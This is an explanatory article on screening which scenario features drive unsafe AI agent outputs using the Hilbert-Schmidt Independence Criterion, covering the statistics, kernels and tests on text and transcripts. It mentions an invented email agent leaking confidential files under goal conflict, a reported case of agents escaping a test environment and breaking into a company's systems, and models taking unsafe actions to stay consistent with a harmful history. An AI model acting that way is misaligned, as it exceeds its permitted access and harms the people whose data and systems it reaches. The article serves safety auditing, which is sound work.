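# Screening for the input features that drive unsafe AI outputs with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

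## The screening question and the ideas it rests on

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. With suitable settings, it is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise, whatever shape the relationship takes. Engineers who work with slow computer simulations use it for *screening*, which means running the simulation a few hundred times with varied inputs, then separating the inputs that have a detectable influence on the result from those that don't. The procedure only needs a system that turns inputs into outputs and can be run repeatedly, so it can also find which features of a prompt, a scenario or a deployment setting are associated with unsafe outputs from an AI system.

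*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, defines "black-box" access as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. It reports that third parties often get no more than this, at the developer's discretion. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that companies resist deeper access because of trade secrets and privacy. Their experiments suggest that black-box testing can still answer some questions fairly well. In one task, an auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, and more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. That gap has the same form as the gap between the unsafe rates with and without some feature. But the classifiers were small and trained on synthetic data, and some access to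 internals was important for detecting lies by large language models.

Investigators can lack even black-box access, which rules out any method based on running the system. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigators had six days and could not query the main model involved.

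A tester who can query the system can vary many features of the input, such as the instructions, the stakes in the scenario, the presence of a human reviewer, and the amount of irrelevant text. Studying any one of these properly takes many runs and a lot of transcript reading. The screening question is which features are worth studying that closely.

### An invented example

The following experiment is an invention. Nobody ran it, and its numbers describe no real system.

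An AI agent handles a company's email and can send, forward and delete messages. A tester lists 12 *factors*, meaning input features that can vary from one run to the next. One is whether the scenario contains a goal conflict, so that the agent's instructions pull against what the company now wants. For each *run* (one execution of the agent on one scenario) the tester draws a value for every factor at random, independently of the other factors. The tester then records an *unsafe label*: 1 if the agent does something unsafe, such as leaking a confidential file, and 0 if not. After 400 runs, 32 labels are 1, a *base rate* of 8%. For the goal-conflict factor the counts are these:

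| | Unsafe | Safe | Runs | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 24 | 176 | 200 | 12% |
| No goal conflict | 8 | 192 | 200 | 4% |
| All runs | 32 | 368 | 400 | 8% |

The design has a real counterpart in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), which also drew 12 factors independently at random. Several of its settings were AI email assistants.

### Independence and the evidence against it

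A *random variable* is a quantity whose value depends on chance. The goal-conflict factor is a random variable because the tester draws it at random. The unsafe label is one too, because it depends on the randomly drawn factors and because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same scenario can end differently on a second run.

Two random variables are *independent* if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Equivalently, the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Half of the 400 runs have a goal conflict, and 8% are unsafe. If the two were independent, about 0.5 × 0.08 = 4% of the runs, or 16, would have a goal conflict and be unsafe, but the tester counted 24.

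Chance alone could produce some excess over 16, and a statistical test gives a rule for deciding when the excess is too large to attribute to chance. The *null hypothesis* is that the factor and the label are independent, and the alternative is that they are dependent. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from what independence predicts as the one observed. If chance alone had divided the 32 unsafe runs between the two halves of the experiment, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 8, in either direction, would occur about once in 200 repetitions, so the p-value is about 0.005. Tests based on HSIC work the same way, with the HSIC value in place of the count.

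Before looking at the data, the tester fixes a *level*, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The level limits the probability of a false alarm, so at a 5% level, a factor with no effect has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a dependence that exists, and it grows with the number of runs and the size of the effect. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a factor has no effect, because the test may have had too little power to detect one.

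A low p-value is also easy to over-read. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) write in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that many investigators believe a positive result at the 5% level has only a one in 20 chance of being wrong, when the true figure can be one in three or worse. Suppose 3 of the email agent's 12 factors matter and each test has a power of 30%. On average, the tests detect 0.9 factors that matter and 0.45 that don't (5% of the other nine), so a third of the detections are false. With a power of 80% and the same 5% level, the share drops to about one in six.

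Screening gives a yes or no for each factor, while *ranking* puts the factors in order of influence. The results can differ, because with enough runs a very weak factor will pass the screening test and still rank near the bottom. Marrel (2022), in *Statistical approaches in nuclear safety problems*, therefore screens with p-values and ranks with a version of HSIC rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

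Screening finds patterns over many runs, but it can't explain a single output. Of the 200 runs with a goal conflict, 176 were safe, and 8 of the 32 unsafe runs had no goal conflict. Given the 4% unsafe rate without a conflict, about 8 of the 24 unsafe runs with one would probably have happened anyway, and the counts can't be used to identify which 8. A tester who wants to know why the agent leaked a particular file has to investigate that run.

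### Where simpler tools fail

Correlation can miss a relationship that changes direction, as *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (De Lozzo and Marrel, 2014) points out. This applies both to the ordinary (Pearson) coefficient, which measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and to Spearman's rank version, which measures how consistently one rises or falls with the other. Suppose that a third of the email scenarios have low urgency, a third medium and a third high, and that the unsafe rates are 11%, 2% and 11%. Both coefficients are exactly zero, even though the unsafe rate depends on urgency. Correlation would be enough for the goal-conflict factor, because zero correlation implies independence when factor and label each take only two values. But it can fail for graded factors such as urgency or context length, and it is unsuitable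 for factors such as the wording of an instruction, whose values have no natural order.

Another approach is to pick a baseline scenario and change one factor at a time. The findings hold only near the baseline, although Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of knowing that any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. *History Anchors* (2026) reports that four leading models never chose an unsafe action under a neutral system prompt, even after a history of harmful steps, but did so 91% to 98% of the time when one added sentence asked them to stay consistent with that history. A tester whose baseline was the neutral prompt would have seen no harm from the history. The method also covers few scenarios. Twelve factors with two values each allow 4,096 combinations, and a one-at-a-time design tests 13 of them. Because outputs vary by chance, each of those 13 scenarios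 needs many repeats to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 12%. Dividing 400 runs among them gives each about 31, so every comparison is 31 runs against 31, whereas the random design compares roughly 200 with 200 for every two-valued factor at once. Engineers can fix the dependence on the baseline by repeating the exercise from many random starting points (the Morris method), but this takes more runs. The plain version is still common, and Saltelli and colleagues found it in 42% of the sensitivity analyses in their sample of highly cited papers.

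Sobol' indices avoid both of these problems by measuring the share of the output's variance that each input accounts for. The first-order index of an input X for an output Y is Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y), the variance of the average output as X changes divided by the total variance. For goal conflict, the average label is either 0.12 or 0.04, which has a variance of 0.0016. The label's total variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the index is about 0.02. A factor can triple the unsafe rate and still account for only 2% of the variance, since most of the variation between runs comes from elsewhere. The classical objection to these indices is that they take too many runs to estimate. The standard design redraws some inputs while holding others fixed. Da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023) state in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels* that it needs (p + 1)n runs to estimate all first-order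 indices of p inputs, where n is the size of the basic sample. With 12 factors and n = 400, that makes 5,200 runs, and the tester cannot reuse old ones. Iooss and Lemaître (2014) report in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* that estimating a single input's index to within 10% usually takes around 10,000 runs.

The number of runs required is now a weaker objection to first-order Sobol' indices, because newer estimators, including the one that da Veiga and colleagues propose, work from one ordinary random sample. The goal-conflict index above needed only the original 400 runs. Total indices, which also include an input's interactions with other inputs, still need many runs under the standard design. However many runs are available, a first-order index measures only changes in the average output, so it is zero for an input that makes a severity score more erratic without changing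 its mean. This cannot happen with a 0/1 label, because its average determines its whole distribution. HSIC's advantage over first-order Sobol' indices is therefore small for a yes-or-no label and a handful of two-valued factors, and larger when the output is a severity score or a whole transcript.

### Where the method came from

HSIC comes from machine learning. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced it in 2005 in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. At first it had no threshold for deciding whether variables were dependent, which it needed because an estimate from a finite sample comes out a little above zero even for independent variables. Two years later, Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues supplied a test in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*. They tried it on pairs of variables that were dependent but uncorrelated, a case that rank correlation cannot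 detect, and on English and French records of the Canadian parliament, where the task was to detect the dependence between a text and its translation. The second experiment matters for AI systems because their inputs and outputs are often text.

Da Veiga (2013), working at the French energy research institute IFP Energies nouvelles, applied dependence measures to simulators in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*. Machine-learning researchers already used these measures to choose which features to feed a model, and Da Veiga argued that screening a simulator's inputs is the same problem. Nuclear-safety researchers at the French atomic energy commission (CEA) and the utility EDF took up the idea quickly. Their codes had dozens of uncertain inputs, and they could run them only a limited number of times. De Lozzo and Marrel, both at the CEA, developed versions of the test for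 small samples. Iooss and Marrel (2017), in *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments*, then screened 27 inputs of a code that simulates a loss of coolant in a reactor. Seven inputs passed. The selection hardly changed between 200 and 800 runs, though one or two extra inputs with very low HSIC values also passed at the smallest sample size.

Marrel describes a later study of a similar accident. The simulation had 96 inputs, and each run took more than an hour. The team made 889 runs and kept about 20 inputs. The standard Sobol' design with the same basic sample would have needed 97 × 889 runs, or more than 86,000, which would take nearly ten years on one machine. A fast statistical approximation built on the selected inputs reproduced 82% of the variance in the peak temperature. The remaining 18% includes both the approximation's errors and the effects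 of the 76 discarded inputs, so the screening cannot have removed much that affected the peak temperature.

Most of this work assumed that the inputs vary independently, as the email agent's 12 factors do by construction. Dependent inputs are a current research topic, and *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) extends HSIC indices to them.

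## How HSIC measures dependence

If unsafe behavior were independent of goal conflict, we would expect 16 of the email agent's runs to be unsafe and have a goal conflict, but the tester counted 24. HSIC combines differences like this into one number. It also works for text and for numbers with many possible values, where a table of counts would have few or no runs in each cell.

### Kernels and features

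A *kernel* k takes two values and returns a similarity score. It has to be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that for any values x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) explains that this condition matters because it lets us turn each value x into a list of numbers φ(x), its *features*, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). We compute the inner product by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

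The simplest kernel, the equality kernel, is 1 if the two values are the same and 0 if they differ. For the goal-conflict factor, its features are (1, 0) for a run with a conflict and (0, 1) for a run without one. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²), falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two numbers move apart. Its feature list is infinitely long, but this isn't a problem because HSIC is computed only from the values of k.

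The *mean embedding* of a distribution is its average feature vector. With the equality kernel, the embedding is the list of probabilities, so the unsafe label has the embedding (0.08, 0.92). With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the only feature is the number itself, so the embedding keeps only the mean of the distribution.

### Covariance between features

Let k and φ belong to the factor X, and let l and ψ be the kernel and features for the label Y. The *cross-covariance operator* C collects the covariance of every feature of X with every feature of Y. When the feature lists are finite, C is an ordinary matrix. With equality kernels, each entry is the observed share of runs in a cell minus the share that independence predicts:

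| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.44 − 0.46 = −0.02 |
| No goal conflict | 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 | 0.48 − 0.46 = 0.02 |

HSIC is the squared *Hilbert-Schmidt norm* of C, which is the sum of the squares of its entries. Here this sum is 4 × 0.02² = 0.0016.

With infinitely many features, the matrix can't be written out, but C is still defined exactly as the operator for which the inner product of f with Cg equals the covariance of f(X) and g(Y), for all functions f and g built from the two kernels' features. The sum of squares is finite if both kernels are bounded.

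Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from canceling, but it also removes their sign. The tester can't tell from a value of 0.0016 whether a goal conflict makes the agent more or less dangerous, and has to go back to the unsafe rates to find out.

### The distance between two distributions

HSIC can also be derived by comparing two distributions. The *joint distribution* of X and Y is the one the runs come from. The *product of the marginals* is the distribution a tester would get by taking the factor from one run and the label from another, unrelated run. X and Y are independent exactly when these two distributions are the same, so the distance between them is a natural measure of dependence.

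The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions. (The name comes from an equivalent definition: among all functions of norm at most 1 that the features can build, take the one whose average differs most between the two distributions.) For pairs (x, y), the usual kernel is the product k(x, x′)l(y, y′), whose features are all the products of a feature of x with a feature of y. The embedding of the joint distribution minus the embedding of the product of the marginals is then the cross-covariance operator C, so HSIC is the squared MMD between them. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, multiply out the square and get a formula that contains only kernels:

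HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[ E[k(X, X′) | X] E[l(Y, Y′) | Y] ]

Here (X′, Y′) is a second, independent run. With equality kernels, each expectation is the probability of a match. Two random runs of the email agent match on both goal conflict and label with probability 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.44² + 0.48² = 0.428. They match on goal conflict with probability 0.5 and on label with probability 0.8528, and the product is 0.4264. The last expectation is the average, over all runs, of the chance that another run has the same goal-conflict value times the chance that another run has the same label. The first chance is 0.5 for every run, so the average is again 0.5 × 0.8528 = 0.4264. The total is 0.428 + 0.4264 − 2 × 0.4264 = 0.0016, as before.

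### When zero means independence

If X and Y are independent, HSIC is zero for any choice of kernels. The converse holds if the kernel on pairs is *characteristic*, meaning that two different distributions never have the same mean embedding. An HSIC of zero then means that the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals, so X and Y are independent. Gretton (2015) showed in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* that it is enough for k to be characteristic for X and l for Y, even if their product isn't characteristic for pairs. Muandet and colleagues list the equality kernel on a finite set and the Gaussian kernel on numbers as characteristic, and the linear and polynomial kernels on numbers as not characteristic.

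An invented factor for the email agent illustrates the difference. Suppose that the context has three equally likely lengths, coded 1, 2 and 3, with unsafe rates of 12%, 0% and 12%. The base rate is 8%, as before. With linear kernels HSIC is the squared covariance, and *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) points out that a test built on it covers only linear relationships. The covariance here is exactly zero, because the high rates at the two ends balance out. With equality kernels, the three entries of C for unsafe runs are these:

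| Context length | Observed share | Predicted share | Entry of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.04 | 0.0267 | 0.0133 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.0267 | −0.0267 |
| Long | 0.04 | 0.0267 | 0.0133 |

The entries for safe runs have the same magnitudes with opposite signs. The six squares add up to about 0.0021, more than the 0.0016 for goal conflict, even though the linear correlation is zero.

HSIC can miss dependence when only one of its two kernels is characteristic. Gretton's example is a set of points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, with a characteristic kernel for the horizontal position and a linear kernel for the vertical one. The two positions are dependent, but HSIC misses this because the linear kernel retains only the average vertical position, which is zero at every horizontal position. Similarly, if a tester used a linear kernel for a severity score, HSIC would respond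 only to changes in the average score, like a first-order Sobol' index.

The condition on the kernels is stricter when HSIC measures dependence among three or more variables. Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2017) proved in *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* that HSIC can then miss a dependence even if each variable's kernel is characteristic. Universal kernels, whose features can be combined to closely approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, are enough. Screening tests one factor against one output at a time, so it needs only the two-variable result.

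### Estimating HSIC from runs

A tester has n runs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and doesn't know the true distribution. The standard estimate is

trace(KHLH) / n²

- K is the n × n matrix with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j.
- L is the n × n matrix with l(yᵢ, yⱼ) in row i and column j.
- H is the centring matrix I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an n × n matrix of ones.

Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts the mean of each row and each column and adds back the overall mean. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A program can compute the trace by centring K and L, multiplying them entry by entry, and adding up the products. For 400 runs, each matrix has 160,000 entries, so the calculation takes very little compute compared with running the agent.

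Four runs are few enough to do by hand. Let the factor be x = (0, 0, 1, 1) and the label y = (0, 0, 1, 1), with equality kernels, so that factor and label always match. Then K and L are the same matrix:

```
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

Every row, every column and the whole matrix have a mean of 1/2, so centring turns each 1 into 1/2 and each 0 into −1/2. The 16 entry-by-entry products are all 1/4 and add up to 4, so the estimate is 4/16 = 1/4.

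Now let y = (0, 1, 0, 1), so that half the runs are unsafe at each value of the factor. K stays the same, but L becomes

```
1 0 1 0
0 1 0 1
1 0 1 0
0 1 0 1
```

After centring, corresponding entries of the two matrices have the same sign in eight places and opposite signs in the other eight. Multiplying them gives eight products of 1/4 and eight of −1/4, which add up to 0, so the estimate is 0.

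The trace formula computes HSIC by treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which makes it a *V-statistic*. It is *biased* upwards, or too high on average, because the sum pairs each run with itself, and a run always matches itself perfectly. In the four-run example, two unsafe and two safe labels can be arranged in six ways. Two of these, (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), give 1/4, and the other four give 0. If the labels were assigned at random, the average estimate would be 1/12, even though the factor would have no influence.

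The unbiased version, a *U-statistic*, leaves out the self-pairs. OpenTURNS's *Sensitivity analysis using Hilbert-Schmidt Indepencence Criterion (HSIC)*, a documentation page for an open-source library, gives it as

[ trace(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

where K̃ and L̃ are K and L with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 is a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries of K̃. For the same six arrangements it gives 2/3 twice and −1/3 four times, which average to exactly 0. The disadvantage is that an estimate can be negative, although the true HSIC can't.

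*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) notes that the bias of the V-statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. For goal conflict, the V-statistic over the 400 runs is 0.0016, and the unbiased estimate is 0.0014. If the tester shuffled the labels at random, the V-statistic would still average about 0.0002.

Published accounts of HSIC differ. Muandet and colleagues call the trace formula unbiased, but the four-run example shows that it is biased. *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) divides by (n − 1)² instead of n², which raises the result by half a percent at 400 runs but raises the 1/4 in the four-run example to 4/9. Szabó and Sriperumbudur define HSIC as the norm without the square. A tester comparing values from two papers or software packages should first check which version each one uses.

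### Normalised HSIC

The size of HSIC depends on the kernels and on how much each variable varies. If an unsafe output is rare, HSIC is small for every factor. The normalised version corrects for this:

R² = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

R² lies between 0 and 1. For goal conflict, HSIC(X, X) is 0.25 and HSIC(Y, Y) is about 0.0217, so R² = 0.0016 / 0.0736, or about 0.022.

For goal conflict, normalised HSIC equals both the first-order Sobol' index and the squared correlation. The three are always equal when the factor and the label each have two values and the kernels are equality kernels. In general, though, normalised HSIC is not a share of variance. Context length accounts for 4.3% of the label's variance, but its normalised HSIC is 0.031. For a 0/1 label and a factor with m equally likely values, equality kernels give a normalised HSIC equal to the first-order Sobol' index divided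 by √(m − 1). A factor with ten equally likely values could therefore determine the label completely and have a normalised HSIC of only 1/3.

This affects rankings, because a ten-valued factor gets a third of the score of a two-valued factor that explains just as much variance. When neither factor has any influence, the biased estimator does the opposite and gives the ten-valued factor about three times the average score of the two-valued one. Small differences in R² between factors with different numbers of values are therefore weak evidence of which matters more. The factors' indices also don't add up to 1, according to OpenTURNS, so a total of 0.3 doesn't mean the tester has found 30% of the explanation.

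### Distance correlation

In 2007 Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced *distance covariance*, a closely related measure that uses distances instead of kernels. Its square is the three-expectation formula with |x − x′| in place of k(x, x′) and |y − y′| in place of l(y, y′). *Distance correlation* rescales distance covariance to lie between 0 and 1.

The exact relationship between the two measures remained open for several years, until Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that squared distance covariance is four times the HSIC with the kernel

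k(x, x′) = ½(|x| + |x′| − |x − x′|)

The proof starts from the identity |x − x′| = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). The first two terms each involve only one of the two runs, so subtracting the averages removes them. This leaves the −2k(x, x′) term for X and the corresponding term for Y, and their two factors of −2 multiply to 4.

Distance correlation is the square root of normalised HSIC with one particular kernel, so a tester who reports both with that kernel has only one piece of evidence. This kernel is convenient for numerical factors because it has no width to set. But it belongs to a larger family, and Sejdinovic and colleagues found in their experiments that other members can give more powerful tests.

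### Da Veiga's comparisons with Sobol' indices

Da Veiga compared both measures with Sobol' indices on test functions with known influential inputs, repeating each calculation 100 times. The HSIC index in these experiments is the square root of normalised HSIC. Goal conflict would score about 0.15 on this index.

| Test function | Inputs | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with decreasing weights | 10 | 500 | HSIC, distance correlation and first-order Sobol' indices give the same picture |
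| Ishigami | 3 | 200 | HSIC and distance correlation detect an input with a first-order Sobol' index near zero |
| Morris | 30, of which 5 matter | 50 | HSIC and distance correlation separate the 5 perfectly; in many repeats, Sobol' indices confuse them with the rest |
| Sobol'–Levitan | 20, of which 8 matter | 50 and 100 | HSIC and distance correlation score the 8 higher at 50 runs and identify them almost perfectly at 100; Sobol' indices fail at 50 and improve slightly at 100 |

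The measures give different results for the Ishigami function, sin(X₁) + 5 sin²(X₂) + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin(X₁), with all three inputs uniform between −π and π. X₃ appears only as a multiplier of sin(X₁), which averages to zero, so changing X₃ doesn't change the average output. It does change the spread of the output, which HSIC and distance correlation detect. Total Sobol' indices, which include interactions, also detect X₃, but they took 600 runs, while the dependence measures took 200.

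X₃ is detectable because its interaction with X₁ changes the distribution of the output even after averaging over X₁. Not every interaction does this, so Da Veiga's conclusion that distance correlation has the potential to detect any interaction goes too far. Suppose the email agent is unsafe exactly when only one of two coin-flip factors is present. The unsafe rate is then 50% whether or not a given factor is present, so each factor has an HSIC of zero with the label, although the two together determine it.

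In another experiment, Da Veiga replaced the Ishigami output with a 0/1 variable for whether it exceeded 10, which is closer to an unsafe label. HSIC then ranked X₃ as the most important input. A first-order Sobol' index of the same 0/1 variable would also be above zero for X₃, because the output can exceed 10 only when X₃ is far from zero. Much of the gain here therefore comes from changing the output.

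Da Veiga also tried HSIC on a real simulator of how radioactive strontium spreads through groundwater from a waste storage site. The simulator had 20 uncertain inputs, and 300 runs already existed. Using random subsets of 50 runs, HSIC identified the same influential inputs that an earlier study had found using all 300. It also worked when the output was a map of concentrations with 4,096 pixels, which is encouraging for outputs as complex as a transcript.

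These experiments are good evidence that HSIC can work with few runs on a simulator, but they have limits. Da Veiga judged success by how well the scores of influential and non-influential inputs separated over the 100 repeats, without setting a threshold or counting false alarms. The Sobol' indices came from a single estimator, and newer ones might have done better. The same inputs also always gave the same output, whereas an AI agent can behave differently on two runs of the same scenario. At a base rate of 8%, 50 runs of the email agent would contain about four unsafe outputs. With that many runs, a two-valued factor with no influence would have an average R² of about 0.02, as high as the value for goal conflict.

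## Choosing kernels for settings, prompts and transcripts

The kernels determine which differences an HSIC test can detect. For example, if the output is the email agent's final message and the kernel compares only whether messages have an attachment, the test can detect factors that change how often the agent attaches files, but not factors that change only what it writes. A richer kernel can detect any dependence given enough runs, but it may need far more than the tester has. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* gives an extreme example, in which two numbers are independent except that they share the same fifteenth decimal digit. A kernel based on ordinary distance would need an enormous number of samples to detect this link, while one that compares only the fifteenth digits would detect it easily. A tester with a few hundred runs therefore needs kernels suited to the differences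 that the factors are likely to make.

### Categories and numbers

The equality kernel suits factors with unordered values, such as which of five system prompts the agent received. The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice for numbers. R Documentation's *Tests of Independence based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC)*, a manual page for a sensitivity-analysis package, lists the exponential and Matérn kernels as characteristic alternatives and leaves the choice to the user.

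The tester can use either the equality kernel or a Gaussian kernel for ordered levels, such as low, medium and high urgency. The equality kernel ignores the order, so a steady rise in the unsafe rate and a U-shape with the same variance give the same HSIC. If the tester codes the levels as 1, 2 and 3 and uses a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the steady rise gives an HSIC 3.7 times as large as the U-shape. The Gaussian kernel is therefore better if the tester expects a trend, and the equality kernel is safer if the middle level might have the highest or lowest unsafe rate.

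Some numbers need rescaling before the kernel is applied. If context length runs from 500 to 100,000 tokens, a Gaussian kernel wide enough to cover the range gives 500 and 5,000 a similarity close to 1. Using the logarithm of context length avoids this.

### Bandwidth

The σ in the Gaussian kernel is its *bandwidth*, the distance over which similarity fades. Suppose four runs have contexts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand tokens. The matrix K of similarities between runs, also called the *Gram matrix*, looks like this for three bandwidths:

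```
σ = 0.2                σ = 1                  σ = 50
1.00 0.00 0.00 0.00    1.00 0.61 0.14 0.01    1.00 1.00 1.00 1.00
0.00 1.00 0.00 0.00    0.61 1.00 0.61 0.14    1.00 1.00 1.00 1.00
0.00 0.00 1.00 0.00    0.14 0.61 1.00 0.61    1.00 1.00 1.00 1.00
0.00 0.00 0.00 1.00    0.01 0.14 0.61 1.00    1.00 1.00 1.00 1.00
```

At σ = 0.2, K is almost the identity matrix, so each run resembles only itself. The estimate trace(KHLH)/n² becomes trace(HLH)/n², which depends on the labels but not on the factor. With two unsafe runs out of four, the estimate is 1/8 whichever two are unsafe. A permutation test compares the estimate with its values after shuffling the labels. Shuffling doesn't change the estimate here, so the test has no power.

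At σ = 50, every entry of K is close to 1. Centring a matrix of ones leaves only zeros, so the estimate is close to 0 however the labels are arranged.

The harm from a badly chosen bandwidth depends on the data. If a factor has only a few distinct values, a tiny bandwidth turns the Gaussian kernel into the equality kernel, which works well. With a huge bandwidth, the centred K is approximately (x − x̄)(x′ − x̄)/σ², which is the centred linear kernel divided by σ². Dividing every value by the same constant doesn't affect a permutation test, so the test can still detect a straight-line trend, but not the U-shapes and other patterns that were the reason for using HSIC.

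Testers usually set the bandwidth with a rule of thumb. In *Adaptive Test of Independence Based on HSIC Measures*, Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019) mention using the median or the mean of the distances between pairs of runs. In their simulations, they start from the standard deviation. They note that the usual rules have no theoretical guarantee.

The median rule fails when most runs share one value. If the number of earlier warnings in a scenario is 0 in 80% of runs, at least 64% of pairs are at distance 0, so the median distance is 0 and the Gaussian kernel is undefined. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses HSIC to check whether the features learned by a neural network are independent. Its data also contain many zeros, because the network sets negative values to zero, and it uses the standard deviation of the positive values instead of the median.

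Albert and colleagues also worked out how the best bandwidth depends on the number of runs, n. Widening the kernel blurs fine patterns, but narrowing it makes the estimate noisier. For one numerical factor and one numerical output, the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2δ+1)), where δ measures how smooth the dependence is. If δ = 1, eight times as many runs call for half the bandwidth. A tester can't apply the formula directly because δ is unknown.

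### Text

The best evidence on kernels for language-model text comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether companies that sell access to a model serve the model they advertise. It uses the MMD to measure the distance between completions from the service and completions from a reference copy. This is close to screening with a two-valued factor. If half the runs have each value and the factor takes an equality kernel, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared MMD between the outputs of the two groups. For goal conflict and the unsafe label, the squared MMD is 0.0128, which gives the HSIC of 0.0016 found earlier.

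Gao and colleagues compared three kernels for completions:

| Kernel | Similarity of two texts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 if the texts are identical, otherwise 0 | Long texts almost never match exactly |
| All-substrings | Total matches between their substrings, counting repeats | Expensive to compute |
| Hamming | Number of positions with the same token | Can miss some differences however large the sample |

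The one-hot kernel is the equality kernel applied to whole texts. With long texts its Gram matrix is close to the identity, so it fails for the same reason as a kernel with a tiny bandwidth. The Hamming kernel had the most power of the three, although it is the only one not guaranteed to eventually detect every difference. Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with up to 50 tokens per completion. The altered models either ran at reduced numerical precision or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text later. With an average of 10 completions per passage, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting 16-bit precision, the mildest reduction. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 each, and flagged 11.

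The 77.4% figure doesn't apply directly to screening. The kernel gave any two completions of different prompts a similarity of 0, so if every run of the email agent had its own scenario, every pair of runs would have a similarity of 0. The Hamming kernel also depends on alignment, so adding one word at the start of a message can remove nearly all its matches with an otherwise identical message.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found more limits in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which applied the Hamming test to models at 8-bit precision. For smaller models, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what a test at the 5% level achieves by chance. For larger models, the power fell when the service answered only some queries with the altered model. This is because the squared MMD is proportional to the square of the share of outputs that come from the altered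 model, so at a 20% share it is only 4% of its full value.

### Embeddings

An *embedding* model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A Gaussian kernel on these lists treats paraphrases as similar, which the Hamming kernel can't do. But HSIC then measures dependence between the factor and the embedding, and the Gaussian kernel is characteristic only for the embeddings, so the test can't detect any distinction the embedding discards. If "I deleted the backup" and "I did not delete the backup" get the same list, the test can't separate them at any bandwidth or with any number of runs.

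Differences in text can be subtle. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers built on four text encoders to tell the outputs of full-precision models from those of reduced-precision versions. With 10,000 training texts per version, accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, although earlier work had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But a classifier judges one text at a time, so a test on hundreds of texts might still find a small difference.

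Embeddings also have many coordinates, most of which may be unrelated to the factor. In an experiment in *Learning Representations for Independence Testing*, a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth easily detected a dependence between two coordinates when there were 4 in total, but struggled when extra noise coordinates raised the total to 10 or 15. The noise dominates the distances between runs, so the kernel mostly compares noise. A tester can reduce this problem by embedding only the relevant part of the output, such as the agent's stated reason for an action.

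### Whole transcripts

A transcript of an agent's run may contain dozens of steps of messages, tool calls and tool results. One option is to reduce the transcript to a short summary, such as which tools the agent called, and use the equality kernel on the summary.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compared the equality kernel on tool calls with tests on text. They recorded which tool each model picked from several that did the same job, such as three calendar tools. With 20 such situations and 50 samples of each, the equality kernel and the Hamming test on text both distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The researchers then added system prompts of the kind that service providers insert, without changing the model. The Hamming test wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for the test on tool calls.

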